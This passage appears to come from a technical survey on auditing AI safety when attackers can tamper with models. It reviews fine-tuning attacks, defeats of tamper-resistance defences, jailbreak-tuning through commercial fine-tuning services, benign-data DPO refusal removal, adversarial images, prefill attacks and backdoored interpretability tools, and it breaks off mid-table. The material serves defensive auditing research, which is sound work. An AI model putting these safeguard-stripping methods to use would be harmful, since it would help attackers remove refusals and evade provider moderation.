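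Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI did the fine-tuning. They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, strong training software and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, and who could collect specialist data but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. One round of training rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero while keeping its general ability. Another trained it on biology tasks with a web browser. A third used 264 hacking exercises in which the model had to find a hidden piece of text.

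They compared the results with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had rated below High. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse, to approximate what an attacker could get through jailbreaks.

On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the other three. On four further tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit, it scored about the same as o3 on average and roughly three to five points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

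The hacking training raised scores on professional-level exercises only slightly, within the margin of error, and they stayed below o3's. In simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute these poor results mostly to general weaknesses, such as giving up too early and mismanaging time, which training on a few hundred exercises did not fix.

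OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either area, and the company released gpt-oss. That conclusion relies on a comparison with o3, which OpenAI had rated itself. The SecureBio results also left only a thin margin in biology. The test could establish only a minimum. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small, that their tools were basic, and that restoring the documents OpenAI had filtered from the original training data might have raised the scores.

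Even so, it was a large step beyond earlier practice. According to Wallace and colleagues, developers of previous open models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, estimated harm from how often the released model refused unsafe prompts. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), published a month before gpt-oss, says that Meta generally gave no quantitative estimates of dangerous capabilities for its Llama models. It also found no sign in public disclosures that developers of open models were comprehensively testing how their models behave once the safeguards are removed.

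### Why refusal rates mislead

When a model refuses to answer test questions, its score can be accurate for the published copy but irrelevant to anyone prepared to alter it. One of OpenAI's biology tests asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused, while human experts scored about 20%. After fine-tuning, the model scored higher than the experts.

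A refusal rate can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The original gpt-oss never refused OpenAI's hacking tasks, so an auditor who looked only at refusals would have given it the worst possible cybersecurity score. But its hacking ability was modest, and fine-tuning barely changed it.

The better measure is therefore what the altered model can do on tasks that the attacker did not use in training. This also avoids counting broken models as dangerous ones. TamperBench reports that one version of Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned to maximise harmful compliance without regard for general ability, dropped from 59% to 18% on the knowledge test. It would answer almost anything, but there was little reason to trust the answers. Auditors can still report refusal rates, which matter to people who run the model as published.

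### Risk beyond what is already available

Developers often object that an audit should count only marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what people can already get. If an equally capable open model has already been downloaded thousands of times, withholding another prevents very little harm. Wallace and colleagues gave the comparison with existing open models more weight than OpenAI had in previous releases. On most of their biology tests, some existing open model scored at or near the level of the original gpt-oss.

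OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm but not the other models, which probably would have scored higher with the same training, so the comparison if anything overstated the relative danger of gpt-oss. But it covered only test scores, and a model that is easier to fine-tune or invents fewer facts might help an attacker more than its score suggests.

A bigger problem appears when developers apply the marginal test repeatedly. Let $c_k$ be the capability of the $k$-th open release after alteration, and suppose that a release passes if it exceeds the best earlier one by no more than a small amount $\delta$. If the series starts from capability $c_0$, then after $n$ releases the only guarantee is

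$$c_n \le c_0 + n\delta.$$

Ten small increases in risk can add up to a large one, even if each developer could truthfully say that its own model added little. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and want developers to consider absolute risk too. A fixed limit on capability would stop this accumulation, while the marginal comparison shows what releasing a particular model would change.

Marginal risk is a reason not to attribute all of the danger to one release, but the test is still necessary. Nobody can tell how much danger an altered model adds beyond those already available until they measure what it can do.

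### Defences meant to survive fine-tuning

A developer might try to build a model that resists alteration. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, one of the best-known methods for this. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates a fine-tuning attack, measures how harmful the attacked model has become, and adjusts the original weights to make such attacks less effective. The paper reported that a model trained with TAR resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning in tests with 28 attacks.

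Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reran three of those attacks with the original code on an updated version of the model released by TAR's developers. They changed only the random seed, which determines the chance elements of training, and ran each attack five times. The test used multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, where guessing gives 25%. In the original report, two of the attacks had failed completely and the other had reached about 45%. In the reruns, the best result for each attack was above 60%, close to the model's score before TAR. The original figures fell within the range of the new ones, so the first evaluation had run each attack too few times.

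Qi and colleagues also investigated why TAR sometimes worked. They found that it made the first few steps of fine-tuning unstable, which probably damaged the model before it could relearn anything. A more gradual start to training avoided most of the instability, and the attack then succeeded consistently. TAR had hindered fine-tuning under certain training settings without making the knowledge hard to recover.

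The defence also lowered the protected model's score on school mathematics problems from 74.4% to 4.8%, because much of the model's output had become nonsense. On one set of harmful requests outside the protected subject, its rate of harmful answers rose from 4.3% to 18.8%.

Other attackers might skip fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested TAR and a defence called SEAM, which aims to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model, in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. They removed a refusal direction from the weights, an edit that takes little compute and needs no gradients. On one standard set of requests to an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, harmful answers rose from 2% to 73% with SEAM and from 5% to 26% with TAR.

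In those figures, a request counts as successful if any of 96 versions of the edit worked. With a single version chosen in advance, SEAM still failed on 58% of requests, but TAR failed on only 6%, almost the same as with no attack. TAR therefore did better than the headline figures suggest, at least against an attacker who makes only one attempt. Kuo and colleagues attribute the failures to harmful knowledge that both defences leave in the model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* likewise argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete measure for open models, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or activations more easily.

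TamperBench applied seven defences to each of three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. It also cites a review of earlier work in which the developers of defences often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, whereas outside testers found that the best resisted several hundred.

### Keeping the knowledge out

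The alternative is to stop the model from learning the dangerous material at all. O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, or 8% to 9% of the total. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects and far worse on questions about hazardous biology.

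Researchers fine-tuned models trained on filtered data on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. The models resisted this fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best defences added after training. For comparison, Che and colleagues found that fine-tuning could undo unlearning within 16 steps.

Filtering does not stop a model from using information supplied in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer before each question, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on chosen subjects, prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. O'Brien and colleagues point out, however, that an attacker who already has the right passage may not need much help from the model.

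A milder filter may achieve little. OpenAI roughly halved the data from several biology sources when training gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues removed refusals from both gpt-oss and o4-mini, which had similar general ability and no such data reduction, and the two models scored about the same on biology.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes filtering medical content out of pretraining data by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. For a model of 1.8 billion parameters, this made pretraining 7,000 times less efficient at teaching medicine, but resistance to harmful fine-tuning was only ten times that of a leading unlearning method. The two ratios measure different things, but they illustrate that a model can know very little about a subject and still learn it fairly quickly.

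Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, measured how quickly an attacker could undo data filtering. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words, and biologists use them to predict, for example, what a mutation will do. The researchers trained models of five sizes, up to three billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering reduced performance on viruses more in the larger models, and restoring that performance cost more. Even so, the most expensive restoration took 12 to 20 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, or $47 to $79. The researchers estimate that undoing O'Brien's filter would cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker already has the text.

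Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, go further and question whether O'Brien's filter caused the resistance at all. Each attention layer in a model uses two matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, to decide how much one position in a text should draw on another. Multiplying one by a number $\alpha$ and dividing the other by it changes nothing in the model's behaviour, because

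$$(\alpha W_Q x)^\top (\alpha^{-1} W_K x') = (W_Q x)^\top (W_K x').$$

The rescaling changes how the model learns. Measured on the original scale, a step of plain gradient descent now moves $W_Q$ by $\alpha^{-2}$ times the usual amount and $W_K$ by $\alpha^2$ times. An attacker can therefore make a model quicker to fine-tune without adding any knowledge to it. Rosati and colleagues conclude that containing little harmful information does not by itself guarantee that a model will relearn slowly, and they construct an example that contains none and relearns in a single step.

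They tested the idea on O'Brien's own models, with 293 steps of training on hazardous-biology questions:

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on unseen questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, then rescaled | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Rosati and colleagues suggest that filtering may have "little to no" effect on tamper resistance once an attacker can rescale. The table only partly supports this. Rescaling removed the filtered model's disadvantage on the training questions, but it closed only about three-fifths of the gap on unseen questions, which better measure recovered knowledge. The remaining six-point gap could be real or noise, because each model had only three runs and training was much shorter than in O'Brien's attacks. The proof is stronger evidence than the experiment, and it means that an auditor can't infer tamper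 resistance from the fact that a developer filtered the data.

### What the attacker can spend

Anyone with enough data and computing power could teach a released model whatever a model of that size can learn. A claim such as "this model can't help with biological weapons" is therefore incomplete without a stated limit on the attacker's data and computing power.

Qi and colleagues compare this to the ratings for safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. It doesn't cover an hour-long attack or an unusual drill, and buyers can decide whether that protection is enough.

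For a language model, the equivalent of the tools and the 15 minutes is the attacker's data, computing power and skill. The studies above assumed very different amounts:

| Test | Attacker's data | Computing power | Skill | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues on TAR | Biology text that TAR had targeted | 1,000 steps, five runs per attack | Ordinary fine-tuning | Best runs recovered most of the lost accuracy |
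| O'Brien and colleagues on filtering | 24,453 biology documents, used twice | 10,000 steps, about $50 per run | Ordinary fine-tuning | Resistance for up to 10,000 steps |
| Maiwald and colleagues on filtering | The viral proteins that the filter had removed | $47 to $79 for the largest model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Full recovery |
| Wallace and colleagues on gpt-oss | Public, internal and synthetic specialist tasks | Seven-figure dollar budget | A leading laboratory's methods | Biology about level with o3 or below, hacking below it |

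The budget should also include the number of attempts. TAR looked strong when each attack ran once but weak when each ran five times, and Kuo's results also depended heavily on how many versions of the edit the attacker could try.

O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps isn't very much in absolute terms. Someone who can run a hundred steps almost certainly has the equipment and expertise to run thousands. They expect the main obstacle to be getting good training data. The harmless stand-in data and tests they used cost other researchers more than $200,000 to produce, and dangerous data might be much harder to assemble.

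How hard it is for an attacker to get training data depends on the subject. The proteins in Maiwald's study came from a public database, so the attacker's data cost nothing. Data may also become easier to get over time. Wallace and colleagues produced part of their biology training set by having a language model plant errors in published laboratory protocols. Once someone has published a harmful dataset, later attackers can get it for free. An auditor who assumes that data is scarce should say so, because that assumption can fail even if the model doesn't change.

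The budget has a natural upper limit because an attacker who could build an equally capable model from scratch gains little from the release. Wallace and colleagues excluded such attackers for this reason. Below the limit, auditors can report results at several budgets and let readers choose among them. *TamperTest* offers a tool for this, which tracks a model's safety and abilities throughout fine-tuning instead of only before and after.

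### Weakening a model without meaning to

Many people alter open models for ordinary reasons, such as making them better at a company's own tasks. In the TamperBench experiments, fine-tuning on harmless data also made models more likely to help with harmful requests, with little loss of ability. O'Brien and colleagues found that training on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not increase knowledge of hazardous biology in their models trained on filtered data. Filtering may therefore be more useful against accidents than against a determined attacker.

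Steering can cause the same kind of accident. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, considered a company that steers a model to make it more useful and offers it to customers who can only send it prompts. To stop the model from refusing harmless requests, they derived one steering vector from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with an agreeable reply and a refusal. In Llama 3 (eight billion parameters), the vector reduced refusals of harmless requests from 2% to zero, but it also raised compliance with 400 harmful requests from 2% to 38.5%.

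That is a poor tradeoff. The compliance vector was at least intended to make the model more agreeable, but a vector that only encouraged answers in JSON, a standard data format, had a similar though smaller effect. In the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, it raised the share of valid JSON from 61% to 74% and harmful compliance from zero to 11.5%. When Xiong and colleagues added an automated attack that rewrites requests until one succeeds, the attack succeeded 77% of the time without steering, 89% with the JSON vector and 95% with the compliance vector.

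The paper traces the effect to the first few words of the answer, which both vectors made less likely to be a refusal. In an early trial, including harmful prompts in the data for the steering vector reduced the damage.

In this case the attacker needs no access to activations, because the company has already steered the model. Someone auditing the company's product should therefore test the steered model with ordinary text prompts. A developer that releases weights can't foresee every use, but it can check whether a few common adaptations weaken the model's refusals and warn users if they do.

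Even a company that leaves the weights alone can change a model's behavior by attaching something to it. A sparse autoencoder is an interpretability tool that translates a model's activations into a small number of active features, which people can often understand, then converts them back into activations. Some users run the model with the tool in place to strengthen or suppress particular features. Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, altered only the part that converts features back into activations. With the tampered tool inserted, three open models often added an unrequested line to the programs they wrote. The line was harmless and easy to spot, but an attacker could choose a different one. In another version of the attack, the model added the line in response to a cue in the prompt, such as a particular year.

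The model's weights were identical to the published ones, so comparing the two would reveal nothing. Several of the usual quality measures for the tool also changed relatively little. This failure should count against the system that includes the tool rather than against the released model, because the attacker's training put the behaviour into the tool, much as a soft prompt can encode the text it makes a model produce. An auditor who examined only the model would miss the failure.

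## What outside users of a hosted model can reach

A provider that keeps a model on its own servers decides what customers can send and what they get back. People often call such a model "API-only", but the term is too broad to show what an attacker can do. It covers several kinds of access, and a provider may sell more than one of them for the same model.

| Kind of access | What an outsider can send | What an outsider can see or change |
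|---|---|---|
| Chat app | Text, and in many apps images and files | The written answer |
| Standard API | The same, plus standing instructions for the model | The answer, and on some services token probabilities or the opening words of the reply |
| API for approved customers | The same | A more permissive version of the model |
| Fine-tuning service | Training examples, or a rule for scoring answers | The weights, indirectly |
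| Open model run by a hosting company | Text, or raw vectors if the server software allows it | Whatever the host has switched on |
| Steering service | Text and a choice of internal features | Activations, within the provider's limits |

Audits can easily overlook model versions offered only to approved customers. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) mention "cyber-permissive" versions of Gemini 4 for defensive security work, available only to customers on an approved list. An audit of the standard Gemini 4 would not cover them.

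### Fine-tuning services

Fine-tuning lets a customer change a model's weights without seeing them. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains a copy of the model on them, and the customer then sends requests to that copy. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies fine-tuning as white-box access, a level above seeing embeddings or token probabilities, though a fine-tuning customer may not get to see either.

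Most of the newest models are missing from these fine-tuning services. Google made fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available on 20 November 2026, a month after doing so for three other Gemini 3 models. It released several Gemini 4 models in the same two months without announcing tuning for them. Google also sells reinforcement learning on two Gemini 3 models, and customers write the scoring rule, according to Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*. Wallace and colleagues used reinforcement learning to remove refusals from gpt-oss.

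OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never tuned a model lost access in May 2026, and the remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Models they have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

An auditor has to check every company that hosts a model, not just its developer, because a host may sell fine-tuning even if the developer stops. Microsoft sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models. In May 2026, its *Customize a model with fine-tuning* listed GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini, with GPT-5 in private preview. In July, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed only one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku, which dates from March 2024.

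The security problem has been public since 2023, when Xiangyu Qi and other researchers weakened GPT-3.5's refusals by fine-tuning it on about ten harmful examples. Providers have since added checks. Microsoft's service scans the training data and rejects a job if it finds content above a set level of harm, then tests the finished model before the customer can deploy it. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes testing the finished model in 13 categories of harm and blocking any model that fails too often in one of them.

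Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-Tuning*, argue that the early studies show little about services with such checks, so they attacked newer ones. They hid 100 harmful examples among 4,900 harmless ones, because about 2% was the largest share that consistently got past moderation. Their most effective method also attached a jailbreak phrase to each harmful example and used the same phrase when questioning the tuned model. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then gave detailed answers to nearly every harmful request in a standard set of 60, though Google's service did not screen training data at the time. Each fine-tuning job cost about $50 on average.

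Later attacks needed no harmful data. In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs*, Yoon, Jeung and colleagues (2026) used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. They uploaded ten examples, the minimum OpenAI accepted. Each contained a harmless request, such as one for a guide to growing vegetables, with a helpful answer marked as preferred and a refusal marked as rejected.

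For a request $x$, preferred answer $y^+$ and rejected answer $y^-$, DPO minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the original, $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. Training can lower this quantity by making the helpful answer more likely or the refusal less likely. Yoon and colleagues took the helpful answers from the original model, which already tended to write them, so the main lesson left to learn was not to refuse. Nothing in the formula confines that lesson to vegetables.

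Compliance with 300 harmful requests started between 6% and 12% and rose to 59% for GPT-4o, 70% for GPT-4.1, 55% for GPT-4.1 mini and 82% for GPT-4.1 nano. No job cost more than $1.70. When the researchers replaced the refusals with other unwanted text, GPT-4o's compliance reached only 21%, which supports their explanation.

This attack avoids the problem of forced output, since ten pairs about harmless chores contain no dangerous content. However, an AI judge rated whether the answers were harmful, not whether their instructions would work.

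Microsoft tells customers that ten examples are too few "to noticeably influence model responses". That may be true for teaching a model a company's house style, but it is bad guidance for an auditor deciding how small a dataset to worry about.

Screening the uploaded data does little to stop such attacks. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) ran attack datasets through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged nothing in most of them. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about an older attack that used ten harmless questions and answers. However, OpenAI consistently blocked that attack on the GPT-4.1 family, and Yoon and colleagues suspect the company had learned to recognise the pattern. Their own pairs look like data from a customer whose chatbot refuses too much, so blocking them would also turn away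 legitimate customers.

Testing the finished model should work better, because it measures behaviour directly. But Yoon's tuned models became available and then complied with most of the harmful requests, so either the thresholds were lenient or the tests covered different kinds of requests.

Honest customers can cause the same damage. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) considers a provider that tunes models on customers' harmless data. In 84 of 138 cases, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points. Harmful requests could still be distinguished from harmless ones using the models' activations, so a provider might be able to catch harmful requests this way even after refusals weaken.

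Yoon and colleagues also made an ordinary fix to an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, using DPO to stop it from refusing safe requests. Those refusals fell from 8.8% to 0.4%, but compliance with harmful requests rose from 11% to 87%. A company that sells a chatbot built on a tuned model therefore needs an audit of the tuned copy, because results for the original may no longer apply.

### Images and audio

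An image reaches a language model as vectors. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, describe the usual design. A vision encoder $V$ turns the pixels $x$ into vectors, and a further component $P$ converts those into a form the language model can use:

$$e = P(V(x)), \qquad P(V(x + \delta)) \approx e + J\delta.$$

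Here $\delta$ is a small change to the pixels, and the matrix $J$ records how strongly each pixel affects each number in the resulting vectors. A sender can nudge these vectors in many directions by changing the image, but with text can only choose from the fixed embeddings in the model's table.

Even a small image, 224 pixels on each side, gives an attacker $224 \times 224 \times 3 = 150{,}528$ colour values to change. If the attacker may move each value up or down by at most 32 of its 255 steps, most values have 65 possible settings. These settings are close enough together for gradient methods to work, even though they are not quite continuous.

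Control over an image is still weaker than control over a soft prompt. An image can only produce vectors that the encoder can output, so a soft prompt found without that restriction may have no matching image. Image files round colour values to whole numbers, and common formats such as JPEG discard fine detail. The provider may then resize the picture, which blurs small changes together. Attackers can prepare for some of this by optimising each image over several copies with altered brightness and colour, as Jia and colleagues do, so that the result depends less on exact pixel values.

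Audio gives users similar control, because a recording contains thousands of adjustable values per second and an encoder turns them into vectors. Compression and resampling limit that control in much the same way.

The biggest obstacle for outside users is the lack of access to the model's gradients. Attackers get around this by computing gradients on open models, as they do with text.

### Transfer from open models

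An input transfers if someone optimises it on one model and it also works on another. For images, the attacker usually picks a target picture and changes a source picture until several open encoders represent the two alike. With open encoders $f_1, \dots, f_M$, the problem is

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \sum_{m=1}^{M} D_m\big(f_m(x + \delta),\, f_m(x_{\text{target}})\big),$$

where $D_m$ measures the difference between two representations and no colour value may change by more than $\epsilon$. The attacker hopes that an image that fools all the open encoders will also fool the hidden one.

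*One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence for why this works. It compared two open encoders with two open chat models that read images. Their later layers represented the same pictures in similar ways, and the similarity was sometimes greatest a little before the final layer. Nie's attack matches several late layers at once, whereas earlier attacks matched only the final one.

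Attack success rates have risen quickly. In 2023, the AttackBard attack got Google's chatbot Bard to misdescribe about 22% of altered images. Nie and colleagues averaged a 77.1% success rate on ten commercial models, including 77.2% on GPT-5.4 and 81.6% on Claude 4.6, without querying those models while preparing the images. An earlier method using the same open encoders averaged 36.2%.

These figures count a success when the model described the target picture instead of the one a person would see. They therefore measure failures of perception, in which the model may not have done anything it would normally refuse to do. Such failures matter most in products built to interpret pictures. Nie and colleagues also got unsafe images past content moderation.

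The scoring rule also makes a large difference to the results. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) includes results under a strict rule that counts an attack as successful only if its similarity score is at least 0.9. Two other tests measured harmful answers. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) optimised images on the open model Qwen-VL to break refusals, then sent them to hosted models that are now old. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) did the equivalent with text.

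| Test | Input | What counted as success | Rate on hosted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Image | Description of the target picture | 77% on average over ten models |
| *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment* | Image | The same, under the strict rule | 3% on GPT-5.2 to 15% on Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning |
| *Seeing No Evil* | Image | Harmful answer | 17% on GPT-4o, 30% on Claude 3.5, 35% on Gemini 1.5 |
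| *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* | Text | Harmful answer | 47% on GPT-4.1, 19% on GPT-5 |

The tests used different images, requests and judges, so the rows do not form a ranking. The text result is lower for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.1, but it is still notable because all the attacks by other researchers tested on GPT-5 in the paper scored zero.

A newer model may be harder or easier to fool than its predecessor. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found the small GPT-5 models more robust than the small GPT-4.1 models when asked whether an altered picture matched its caption. In *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026), the attack succeeded 69% of the time on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% of the time on Claude 4.7. None of these tests included Gemini 4. An auditor therefore has to measure the transfer rate again for each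 new version of a model.

Image attacks don't require programming access to the hosted model. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) reports tests in which altered pictures were uploaded through the ordinary browser versions of GPT-5, Gemini and Claude. All three described a panda as a dog, and a pizza in terms of elephants. These are selected examples reported without a success rate, but they show that the alterations can survive whatever processing the apps apply.

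### Smaller openings

Some interfaces let the caller write the beginning of the model's reply. In Mishra's test, forcing the first word defeated nearly all of Llama 3.1's refusals. Anthropic's API allowed callers to do this for years but dropped the feature with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Companies that host open models often still allow it, since many of their servers will continue any text a caller supplies.

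Token probabilities help an attacker search for a prompt that works. Someone who sees only the final answer learns that a prompt failed, but not whether it came close. With probabilities, the attacker can change the prompt a little, check whether an agreeable first word has become more likely, and keep the changes that help. Charnock and colleagues add that these probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, such as the size of its internal vectors. Access to probabilities does not let anyone send a soft prompt or edit an activation.

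Hosted models less often accept raw embeddings from outside users. The widely used server program vLLM has an option to accept them in place of text, but it is off by default, and the documentation advises hosts to enable it only for trusted users. A host that enabled it for everyone would let outside users send soft prompts. This would add only modest danger, because vLLM mostly serves open models, which an attacker could download and run anyway, so the attacker would mainly save the cost of hardware.

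A few companies have sold the ability to steer models. In December 2024, the interpretability company Goodfire launched Ember, an interface that let customers strengthen or weaken features inside Llama models. A paying customer of such a service can cause a steering failure found in an audit, provided that the service allows the same features and the same strength.

### Three products built on one model

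Suppose a provider uses one model for a text-only chat app, an API that also accepts images, and a text API with a fine-tuning service. An auditor with full access has found six ways to break the model's refusals. The table shows which results apply directly to each product.

| What broke the refusals | Text chat | API with images | Text API with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A string of real tokens, found with gradients | Yes | Yes | Yes |
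| An altered image, found with gradients | No | Yes, if it survives the file format and resizing | No |
| A soft prompt | No | No, unless some image produces much the same vectors | No |
| Steering | No | No | No |
| Fine-tuning on data the service accepts | No | No | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on data the service rejects | No | No | No, unless a disguised version gets through |

The string counts against all three products because each accepts text. For the image result, the auditor still needs to upload the actual file through the API. If the attack fails there, the auditor has learned something about the model but has not yet found a way to attack the product.

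Steering does not apply directly to any of the three, and its value as indirect evidence about undiscovered prompts is a separate matter. A fine-tuning customer chooses only the training data, and the provider's software changes the weights, so the customer cannot write a steering edit into them as an engineer could. An auditor would do better to submit a fine-tuning job through the service and test the resulting copy. Yoon's results suggest that ten examples and a few dollars may be enough for a conclusive test.

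The table covers what customers can send and change, but not the defences around the model. Microsoft applies content filters and blocklists to nearly all the OpenAI models it hosts. Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* lists fixed filters, filters that customers can adjust, and the option to have a second Gemini model check content. Providers also monitor accounts. Since November 2026, companies that resell Gemini can attach an anonymous label for each user to their requests, so that Google can trace violations to one person without penalising the whole project.

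These defences protect the product and leave the model as it was. Let $p$ be the share of harmful requests that the model answers under some attack, and $d$ the share of those answers that a filter stops. The attack then succeeds against the product at a rate of

$$p(1 - d).$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $d = 0.9$, the success rate is 6% per attempt. If attempts were independent, someone who made 20 would succeed at least once with probability $1 - 0.94^{20} \approx 0.71$. Account monitoring can matter as much as the filter because it may stop the attacker after the third attempt. It is less effective against someone who can keep opening new accounts.

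An auditor who tests with the filters off measures 60%, and one who uses a normal customer account measures 6%. Charnock and colleagues warn that safeguards in the released product can hide a model's capabilities, and they describe arrangements that let evaluators query a version without refusals or with the filters disabled. Those arrangements suit an audit of the model, but an audit of the product needs the filters and monitoring that customers face. The report must state whether the auditor tested the model or the product, and a result for the product holds only until the provider changes the product.

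## Tampering as a stress test for prompts nobody has found

A customer who can only type cannot steer a hosted model or edit its weights. Auditors may still want to do both, even if no attacker could, because a model that fails under tampering may also fail on some prompt that nobody has tried yet. This reasoning depends on a connection between what tampering brings out and what text can bring out, and researchers disagree about how strong that connection is.

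### Why clean prompt tests prove little

Nobody can try every prompt. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $100{,}000^{20} = 10^{100}$ strings of 20 tokens. As Che and colleagues point out, that is far more than the number of particles in the known universe.

Testing a sample gives limited comfort. Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, considers a model that behaves acceptably with the same unknown probability on every request. Suppose an observer starts out treating every value of that probability as equally likely and then sees $n$ acceptable answers. The chance of at least one unacceptable answer in the next $m$ requests is

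$$\frac{m}{n + m + 1}.$$

After 10,000 clean tests, the observer should still expect a 99% chance of at least one failure in the next million requests. This estimate starts from a pessimistic assumption, but it also depends on later requests resembling the tests, and attackers choose their requests to cause failures.

Some failures can't be found by searching for prompts. Hubinger gives alignment researcher Paul Christiano's example of a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors were unknown at the time. The model can check the factors by multiplying them, but a tester would have to factor the number to produce the trigger. An auditor who can edit activations might be able to switch on the bad behaviour directly.

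Defences that look sound in their developers' own tests also tend to fail later. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for models sold as services, describes simple attacks that adapt to their target and almost always succeed against many safety-trained models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites evidence that attackers who know how a defence works can get past most existing guardrails.

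Let $H$ be the harm that results from an attack, $S$ the set of all prompts, $S_0$ the prompts an auditor has tried, and $T$ a class of tampering attacks that includes every prompt as a special case. Soft prompts are such a class, because an attacker can set each vector to the embedding of a real token. Then

$$\max_{s \in S_0} H(s) \;\le\; \max_{s \in S} H(s) \;\le\; \max_{t \in T} H(t).$$

Prompt tests measure the harm from the worst prompt the auditor has found, which may be less than the harm from the worst prompt that exists. Tampering is supposed to put an upper bound on the latter. However, nobody can try every tampering attack, and the worst one the auditor finds could be less harmful than an undiscovered prompt. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether tampering gives a useful upper bound.

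### Sixty-five models that had unlearned biology

In the main experiment, Che and colleagues could not test prompts that nobody had found, so they substituted known text attacks that the defences had not been trained against. They applied eight unlearning methods aimed at hazardous biology to Llama 3 (eight billion parameters) and saved eight versions of the model during training with each method. A public model protected by TAR brought the total to 65 models.

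Every model faced the same 11 attacks. Five used text. Two of these chose tokens with the help of gradients, one searched for strings to which the model gave a high probability, one had another language model write and revise a suffix, and one was a short prefix written by hand. The other six attacks tampered with the model:

- shifting its embeddings
- shifting its activations in one layer
- pruning, which here deleted the least important 15% of the weights
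- fine-tuning on Wikipedia text
- fine-tuning all the weights on biology papers
- fine-tuning a small set of added weights on biology papers.

Each text attack, and each shift of embeddings or activations, was the same for every question. This guarded against forced outputs.

The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, where guessing scores 25%. It covers the original model and the best version from five of the eight methods.

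| Unlearning method | Before attack | Best text attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama 3) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
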